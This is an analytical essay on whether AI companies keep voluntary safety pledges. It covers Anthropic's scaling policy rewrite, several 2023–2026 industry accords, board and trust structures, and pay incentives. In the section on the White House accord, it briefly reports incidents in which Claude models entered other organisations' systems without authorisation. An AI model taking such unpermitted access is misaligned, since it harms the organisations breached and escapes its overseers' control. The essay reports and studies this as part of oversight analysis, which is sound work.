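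The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it, saying it would spread the work across its research groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team never received the promised share of computing power and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. The promise probably helped to create the team and attract people to it, but it did not secure the chips when other projects wanted them.

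There is better evidence that Google's pledge not to build weapons changed a decision. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract and published AI principles listing applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. That October the company dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked the government certification for parts of the contract, so it may have dropped out because it expected to lose and cited the principles as a more dignified reason.

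Google removed the list in February 2025, ending a pledge that had lasted more than six years. The revised principles instead promise human oversight, due diligence, and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two senior Google executives, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Employees had protested before Google made the pledge, so the staff probably constrained the company in 2018 and the published principles recorded what they had won.

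### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic has published each version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so readers can follow one promise across versions. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fall behind. Anthropic later described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

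The policy did affect what the company built. Anthropic (2026) says it led the company to develop classifiers, automatic filters that check users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company activated these in May 2025, along with tighter security, as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). This is Anthropic's own account of its motives, but the filters exist, and the policy required them before the company had built them.

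Anthropic also changed its own requirements. In the month it activated ASL-3, it amended a footnote to widen the group of insiders whom its security did not have to stop. Anthropic's log of changes (Anthropic, 2026) records that a review in 2024 found that one round of tests had finished three days late. The company extended the permitted interval from three months to six. Its argument that rushed tests are worse may well be right, but it was relaxing a deadline that it had missed.

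More expensive requirements lay ahead. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. Crossing it would have obliged the company to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Two weeks later it released version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer contained the threshold. Williams and Freund's comparison shows how far the text moved:

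| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied duty to pause if safeguards could not keep risks acceptable | Duty to delay only in specified situations that depend on competitors |
| Security against theft by states | A requirement at higher capability levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Written safety case once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Threshold raised to a doubling of the pace of AI progress, with a safety case only recommended |
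| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Added risk reports every three to six months and a roadmap of non-binding goals |

Anthropic did not remove any safeguard in place. Its main argument for the rewrite was the collective action problem. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic had also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Some future safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible without government help. Anthropic could have defined these safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but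 thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but then warmed to it. They think a company should admit its constraints rather than keep a promise it won't follow, and they note that under the old policy Anthropic had a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" and the second let it do so if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund still criticise Anthropic for not correcting people who took the promise as binding. They also think it could have added firm commitments elsewhere, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

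Others were harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the company believed it had broken its word, and in a companion post he wrote that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of its commitment to pause can't get those years back, even though the company has been candid about dropping it.

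The non-binding goals have fared reasonably well so far. One goal Anthropic chose was to find ways around the model's weapons filters at least as effectively as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months before the deadline it had set, though Anthropic also judged the result itself.

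On 30 November 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had dropped its old commitment nine months earlier. That commitment had been in force for more than two years and never led to a publicly known pause. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, states only that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases where it has no duty to.

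The delay might show that the goals of Anthropic's leaders matter more than the wording of its policy, but it might equally be a response to pressure. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. It isn't clear that the delay cost Anthropic much, since its shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Outsiders don't know how much training the company would otherwise have done in those six weeks.

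### Promises that depend on rivals

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie their safeguards to other companies' conduct. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind's framework leaves open whether the company will adopt the measures it describes if others don't adopt similar ones.

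A conditional promise can be sensible in a stag hunt, but its effect depends on the starting point. If two firms begin with strong safeguards and reserve the right to relax them if the other does, neither has a reason to relax them first, so both keep them. If both begin with weak safeguards and promise to strengthen them once the other has, they can wait for each other indefinitely without either breaking its promise. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's rewrite moved the company from a high starting point to a lower one for future safeguards.

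Version 3.0 contains a partial remedy. If Anthropic is about to develop a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it must match their overall standard, delaying if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make "a significant effort" to match it, but does not necessarily have to delay.

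Each condition requires evidence about other companies, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough. One secretive or careless competitor releases it from the duty to match the others' overall standard. A close race releases it from the duty that applies to a leader, and the models of racing predict that the temptation to cut corners is strongest when the race is close.

### Evidence from other companies

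Research on ordinary companies gives little reason to expect much from published values alone. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code of the ACM, a professional association for computing, affects software engineers' decisions. The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, each posing an ethical problem at work, and explicitly told some of them to consider the code when deciding. These participants' answers did not differ detectably from those of a control group. With 168 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect. It also tested a single exposure to a general code in imaginary situations, which differs greatly from a company policy that a manager must sign off before a release.

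For whole companies, the best evidence comes from Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2011), in *The Value of Corporate Values*. They read the websites of all the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, and found that 85% advertised some corporate values. They sorted these into nine groups, such as integrity, teamwork and safety. To learn what went on inside companies, they used employee surveys from the Great Place to Work Institute, a consulting firm, covering 683 companies between 2007 and 2011. Matching a value to the survey data was often simple. For safety, they used employees' average rating of the statement "This is a physically safe place to work".

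The values on companies' websites were uncorrelated with the values that employees saw around them. Managers' answers were no closer to the websites than other employees' were, so it is unlikely that managers held the values but failed to pass them on. The lack of correlation also counts against the hope that published values attract people who share them. The three economists suggest that some firms advertise a value to cover up a poor record, and give BP and safety as an example. The correlations were in fact slightly negative, but too small to distinguish from chance. Companies had applied to take part in the surveys, so the sample probably leaves out many of the worst employers.

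*The value of corporate culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015) concluded in its published version that proclaimed values appear irrelevant to a firm's performance. Firms did perform better where employees considered top managers trustworthy and ethical, but this is a correlation, and staff may simply think better of their managers when business is good. In the earlier draft, performance meant measures such as profitability, market value and customer satisfaction. Managers whom employees trust may also be more careful with dangerous technology, but Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales did not measure that. They did find that publicly traded firms were less able to sustain integrity as a value.

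## Joint pledges and the record of keeping them

A company that makes a demanding promise alone may lose ground to rivals that have promised nothing, which was Anthropic's main argument for dropping its commitment to pause. If rivals sign the same promise together, each can hope that the others will accept the same burden. Fortune reported in July 2026 that AI labs wanted to go further, with government-backed guidance that would hold every company to the same rules at the same time and verify that a slowdown was happening. So far, joint pledges have given the labs shared wording but little verification.

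### What signing together changes

In the stag hunt version of the two-firm example, a firm does better by taking care only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If the rival's pledge raises the firm's estimate from 50% to 75%, the firm switches from rushing to taking care.

However, a rival that plans to be hasty also has a reason to sign, because it earns 2.5 instead of 2 if it persuades the firm to be careful. A signature that requires nothing of the signatory is therefore weak evidence of what it will do. In the original version of the example, where haste against a careful rival earns 4, the firm would choose haste even if it were certain the rival would keep its pledge.

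A shared pledge is more useful to outsiders than separate safety frameworks, which differ so much in wording that comparing them takes an expert. When many companies accept the same list of duties, a researcher can ask the same questions about all of them, and managers at the company that comes last face pressure to explain why.

That pressure depends on somebody checking whether companies keep their pledges. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that when nobody monitors a pledge or penalises a breach, a company can sign and do nothing, do only part of what it promised, or act in ways nobody can verify, while the public believes it has changed. Even a willing company may find some promises hard to keep, because voluntary measures are less likely than law to reorganise the supply chains it depends on.

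### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- use red teams from inside and outside the company to test models for dangers
- share information about risks with governments and each other
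- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy
- reward outsiders who find flaws
- help people recognise AI-made content
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
- research risks to society
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer

At first these promises covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4, so a company that caught up with the leaders without overtaking them had promised very little. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

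Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. For the commitment on risks to society, for example, they checked separately whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. They did not use leaks, press reports or outside analyses.

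The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. The six signatories in the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%, and earlier signatories tended to score higher than later ones. Adverse selection could explain this pattern if weaker companies joined late to benefit from the reputation of the first seven. But several later signatories hardly develop their own models, and Wang and colleagues consider some of the commitments inappropriate for such companies.

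The signatories did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. This commitment covered cybersecurity around the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access them. Eleven of the 16 signatories scored zero, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged a little over 50%.

### What a published score can miss

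A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven and still score badly. A careful company may also prefer to say little about its security, since describing its defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but think companies could disclose more without harming their security or their profits.

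The scores can also overstate how well a company keeps its pledges. They are based on the company's own documents, so a well-written policy can earn a point even if staff ignore it. A yes-or-no indicator gives the same credit to a company that barely meets it as to one that does far more.

Even a perfect score would not show that the pledge had changed a company's behaviour. OpenAI had invited outsiders to test GPT-4 before it signed, so its point for external red teaming may reflect an existing practice. To measure the pledge's effect, a researcher would need to know what each company was doing beforehand. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report six months after making a pledge, listing what they did for each commitment, partly so that readers can tell whether they changed their behaviour. They also recommend precisely worded commitments that specify what evidence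 would count as success and suit each company's business. The White House set up no monitoring in 2023 and gave the public no regular updates on progress.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by the following summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

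According to Fortune (2024), critics had called the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England, "worthy but toothless" because it produced no actionable near-term commitments. Some participants had written an open letter asking for "enforceable regulatory mandates" instead of voluntary measures. The Seoul commitments addressed the complaint about near-term action, but they were still voluntary.

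The easiest part to check is whether the frameworks exist. Williams and Freund count 12 companies with such documents, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had not published one at the time of that count. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit opened, so those can't be credited to the pledge. But Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published in February 2025, the month of the deadline, although xAI produced only a draft. They might have written frameworks eventually, but the deadline probably affected when they published them. This is better evidence of a joint pledge changing conduct than anything in the scores for 2023, and it concerns a duty to publish a document by a set date, which anyone could check.

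The Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model has had less visible effect. It made no exception for what competitors do, yet OpenAI and Anthropic have since made some of their commitments conditional on competitors' conduct. Each company sets its own thresholds, so neither has clearly broken the promise. But these conditions bring back the worry about rivals that signing together was supposed to relieve.

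### Three pledges in ten weeks

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is mostly about who inside and outside a company should check its work. The signatories agreed to four "layers". According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, each company will have "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and will "empower an internal team" to make sure the controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will also assess whether they work. An independent committee of the board will receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

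The accord's most specific part concerns models that hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects this part to incidents that three signatories had disclosed, including four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

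The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. Stan lists the deadlines they agreed:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls |
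| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards that those controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board, which will check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

These commitments vary in strength and in how easily outsiders can check them. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "committed to" having the minimum standards but said only that they "will aim to" hold the board meetings. In January anybody will be able to see whether a company has announced a roadmap, but judging the quality of its internal standards will take access the public doesn't have. Under the four layers, the auditor's findings go to the board, with no promise to publish them.

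The accord may already have had some effect. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced closer access for outside assessors in the weeks after signing it. But both had used outside testers for years and were under pressure over the summer's incidents, so they might have done this anyway.

Six countries, ten companies and several civil society groups signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits the signatories to building a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. They also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools and red-teaming protocols.

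The companies also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. They promised shutdown mechanisms as well, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). French President Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the meeting, named better sharing of alerts about serious incidents as another priority.

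Much of this is a promise to build a common framework jointly. If the framework never appears, it will be hard to say who broke the promise, because policymakers, researchers and developers share the duty to build it.

The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December are the broadest of the three pledges. They grew out of a September meeting that King Charles III convened at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation then ran confidential discussions to develop them, according to its *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that the ten principles include making models "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keeping humans in control of them, and names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories.

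LaCasse considers it unclear how binding the principles are. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) describes them as voluntary, with no penalties, though critics could later quote them against the companies. A critic would need a fairly flagrant case, because almost any developer can argue that its models are honest by design. A company's promise to hire an auditor by 31 December is much easier to check.

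| | White House Accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How specific is the duty?** | Names the teams, auditor and committee each company needs, but leaves the content of its controls largely to the company | Specific about publishing findings in a standard format; the common framework does not exist yet | Broad aims |
| **Who checks?** | The company's own team, an auditor it hires and its board; the task force follows progress | National authorities and independent evaluators | No regulatory system |
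| **By what date?** | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, with none for finishing an audit | No date for the common framework | No reported deadline |
| **What follows a breach?** | No announced penalty | Depends on each country's authorities | No penalty |

### The argument over teeth

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objects that the Paris Call lacks means of enforcement, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared risk limits. Two companies could therefore test similar models in the same way and publish the results in the same format, yet one could release its model and the other withhold it, with both complying with the declaration.

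The signatories argue that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone, and that comparable evaluations are needed soon. Starting with evaluations makes some sense, since companies can hardly agree on a limit before they measure risk in the same way. The declaration could also become enforceable through the national authorities it mentions. But in France, Finland and the Netherlands, developers must already comply with the EU's AI Act whether or not they sign. In a country whose authorities have set or recognised no standards, this part of the promise does not yet apply to anything.

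Defenders of the White House accord disagree about how much it achieves. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters it was "a start", and Amodei used the same words. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, contrasts Amodei's caution with the satisfaction of David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, who said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump argued that self-policing suits the technology because the models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to examine them, a difficulty that would also affect the outside auditors.

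Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, went further and denied that safety and innovation conflict. If he were right, companies would have little need of a pledge, because safety work would not hold back their innovation. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race could reduce the harm. Duball reports that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that deceive consumers.

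The most plausible penalty for breaking the accord is legislation. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to write the four layers into law, and each missed deadline would give supporters of such a law an argument. Trump's opposition to such legislation has so far made the threat weak, but Democrats take control of Congress in January, when the accord's last deadlines fall.

A law could also reach companies that haven't signed. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia did not sign the Paris Call in November, and Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the White House accord. No Chinese developer signed either agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both, so they have made the same promises, but some of their competitors have not.

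## Ownership, boards and pay

The White House accord leaves it to each company's board to make sure that managers fix safety problems. Whether a board does so depends on who appoints its members, whom the law requires them to serve, and how much its members and the staff would lose from a delay. A company can settle much of this in its charter and share structure, which are harder to change than a statement on its website.

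### Whom directors must serve

Directors of an ordinary American company must manage it in the interests of its shareholders. They can usually defend a safety delay as good for business in the long run, but they have less discretion when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), gives the example of Twitter. Even if its directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation.

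A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. OpenAI and Anthropic both have this status. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its public offering, gives its public purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

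Under the law of Delaware, where both companies are registered, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. They must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, $2 million bought about 22,500 shares. Someone harmed by an AI-assisted attack could sue over the injury, but not over how the directors weighed such harm against profit. A shareholder would struggle to win, since directors meet the duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that nobody of sound judgement would approve it.

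Public benefit corporation status allows a board to put safety ahead of profit but rarely requires it to. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the status does not make directors accountable to anyone except shareholders. A company can also give up the status. xAI started as a public benefit corporation in Nevada but had dropped the designation by May 2024, without announcing it.

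### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, which left investors with unusually little formal power. The company also capped their returns and advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no vote. But it offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

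OpenAI's employees had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Many of them also admired Altman, and the board had barely explained why it dismissed him, so nobody can say how much the money mattered. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it could not stop the staff from leaving, and without them it would have controlled very little.

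The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman and attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The dismissal therefore did not test whether a board can stop a dangerous release. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. If so, the directors could not have stopped that release even with everyone's support.

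### What the nonprofit kept in 2025

Investors could not vote for a restructuring, so they then used contracts to press for one. Those who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 could ask for it back if the company did not restructure within two years, and SoftBank reserved the right to invest much less if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It abandoned that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who can take a charity to court for straying from its purpose. The nonprofit's own board had been willing to give up control, so the attorneys general probably did more to preserve it than the nonprofit structure did.

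OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 turned its business into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Despite its minority stake, the Foundation appoints all the directors of the business and can remove them at any time.

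Two of the terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general go further than the ordinary law on public benefit corporations:

- On matters of safety and security, directors of the business must consider only the mission, and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests against it.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, and can halt a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but only observes meetings of the business's board.

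Kolter's position matters because almost everyone else on the Foundation's board was also a director of the business at the time of the restructuring. If those people misjudge a risk as directors of the business, they are unlikely to correct the mistake as directors of the Foundation.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic instead gave the power to appoint directors to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees, the company says, hold no equity in it and do not share in its profits. The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant in November. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, and they choose new trustees by majority vote.

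Newspapers usually report that the trust elects a majority of the board. Ortutay's account of the seven seats is less flattering to the trust:

| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust alone |
| Three | Shareholders in a general vote, in which the founders have 50.1% |
| One | The trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, must consent to any appointment or removal |

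The trust's majority depends on the seventh seat. If the trustees came into conflict with management, they could replace three directors alone but would need the committee's consent to replace a fourth. Gadinis adds that the trust cannot decide what those directors do from day to day. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that, according to the filing, the trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy.

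Anthropic's seven co-founders own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, however many shares Anthropic sells. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow those of public shareholders, and that the share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the company for 90 days. The trust is unusual, but special voting rights for founders are common. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of share.

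The trust has not always used its power to appoint directors. One of its appointees resigned in May 2026, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found the seat still empty on 7 October. At that point the trust's appointees held three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust had gone more than four months without the majority it was entitled to.

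The trustees' independence has limits too. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. He may have been an excellent trustee, but a trustee who cannot own shares may still hope for a job at the company.

### Changing or enforcing the trust

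The trust's powers have no end date, but when Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could alter it without the trustees' agreement. It did not say how large that majority had to be. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

Employees other than the co-founders get a special class of shares for this kind of vote. These shares carry no financial rights and allow votes on only a few matters. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that employees lose them if they join a competitor. Involving the staff protects the trust against founders acting alone, and many of Anthropic's recruits say they joined because of its stance on safety. But many of these employees also own ordinary shares, so they would profit from a release that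 the trust wanted to stop. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive.

An outsider who thought Anthropic was ignoring the trust's rights could do little about it. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that shareholders who want to enforce the trust agreement must have held 10% of the relevant voting shares for at least a year, and must keep them throughout the lawsuit. That stake would cost tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders' company can also enforce the agreement, so enforcement is left mostly to insiders.

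Outsiders can now read the trust agreement, which was still secret in early October. It became public only because Anthropic had to attach it to the filing.

### Who could stop a profitable but dangerous release

At both companies the chief executive can hold back a model. The people who could overrule a chief executive determined to release one have very different powers and face very different losses.

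| | Power over a release | What stopping it could cost them |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's safety committee** | Can halt it directly | Nothing from personal shareholdings that its role requires, but a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would have cost the Foundation $13 billion in 2025 |
| **OpenAI Foundation's board** | Can replace the directors of the business | The same loss to the Foundation, and possibly a revolt by staff |
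| **Anthropic's chief executive** | Decides with the Responsible Scaling Officer whether the risk assessment and release plan are adequate | About $2.1 billion on paper if the shares fell 10% |
| **Anthropic's trust** | Must approve the risk report in one situation; otherwise acts through the directors it elects | No money, but a fight with the founders |

The trust must approve when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems already pose much of the risk. Sharma reports that the board must approve as well. This is a sensible place for a check, because a company in a race will find that argument attractive. If Anthropic argues instead that its safeguards are good enough, the trust has no direct veto.

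The figure for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is based on Lichtenberg's estimate that each co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If Amodei counts only the fifth of his shares he would keep, a 10% fall in their value would cost him about $430 million. The pledge weakens his personal reason to hurry, though he may care just as much about the amount he can give away.

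Delaying a launch would be expensive but affordable for Anthropic. Sharma recommends that boards work out the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments for the 12 months from the end of September at $70.7 billion, or about $17 billion per 90 days if they fall due evenly. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, and its existing models would keep earning money during the delay.

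A longer delay could affect Anthropic's funding. Google can make some of the money it has promised depend on Anthropic's revenue, according to Rijo, although the targets are redacted in the filing. Zinner reports that $10 billion of Google's financing was still to come after the offering. Google's shares carry no general vote, so a contract like this gives it more influence than its ownership does. Zinner cautions that nothing in the filing shows a supplier using such rights to pressure the company.

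### What the structures can achieve

The best argument for these arrangements is that a manager who wants to be careful needs protection from owners who don't. On 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would put off training its next model. An impatient investor at an ordinary company might have responded by gathering votes to remove the chief executive, but that would not have worked at Anthropic, where public shareholders cannot outvote the founders.

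The same votes would protect founders who wanted to rush, because public shareholders could not stop them and the trust might be unable to replace enough directors. Founder control makes a company's conduct depend more on what its founders want, so it reassures only people who trust them. A trust or foundation is supposed to guard against the founders changing their minds, but it can do so only if its members are willing to act against people they have worked with for years.

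The events at OpenAI support the objection that investors and staff can defeat any such structure. Investors can withhold further funding, and staff can leave. However, OpenAI's directors in 2023 had prepared badly and gave staff no reason to support them. A board that had halted a release and published evidence of the danger might have kept many more of its employees. Staff can also push for caution, as Google's did over Project Maven. Directors who want to stop a release need the people who built it to accept the decision, but pay gives some of those people a reason not to.

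### Pay that rewards speed

AI companies pay much of their employees' compensation in shares, which rise in value as the company grows. The shares lose value if the company causes a disaster, which gives employees some reason to be careful, but the share price can't fall below zero. Suppose an engineer owns shares worth $1 million, and releasing a model early has a 95% chance of raising their value by 20% and a 5% chance of causing a disaster that makes them worthless. The expected value of her shares after an early release is 0.95 × $1.2 million = $1.14 million, so she gains on average, however much the disaster would cost the public.

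Promotion can also favour launches over safety, because a manager can easily see that an employee launched a product but not that they prevented an accident. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when people divide their effort between two tasks, strong rewards for the one that is easier to measure draw effort away from the other. If the harder-to-measure task matters enough, an employer may do better by paying a flat salary. For an AI developer, this suggests that reducing rewards for launches might improve safety more than adding a safety bonus.

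Some companies have tried using bonuses to encourage responsible behaviour. In 2024, after Chinese hackers broke into government email accounts that Microsoft hosted, Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security plans. This gives executives a reason to care about the plans, but it protects customers only if the plans address the weaknesses that attackers will use next.

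### A safety bonus in the year of a disaster

On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people, nine of them employees of Transocean, the rig's owner. The damaged well caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. The following spring Transocean told its shareholders that 2010 had been its "best year in safety performance", and its executives received about two-thirds of the maximum bonus for safety.

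Transocean had followed its own formula. Safety made up a quarter of the executives' annual cash bonus, and the company measured it partly by the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked. If 18,000 full-time employees each work 2,000 hours a year, they work 36 million hours in total, or 180 blocks of 200,000, so nine deaths raise the rate by 9 ÷ 180 = 0.05, as much as preventing nine sprained ankles lowers it. A second measure was meant to capture how severe incidents could have been, but Transocean's overall result on it was also good.

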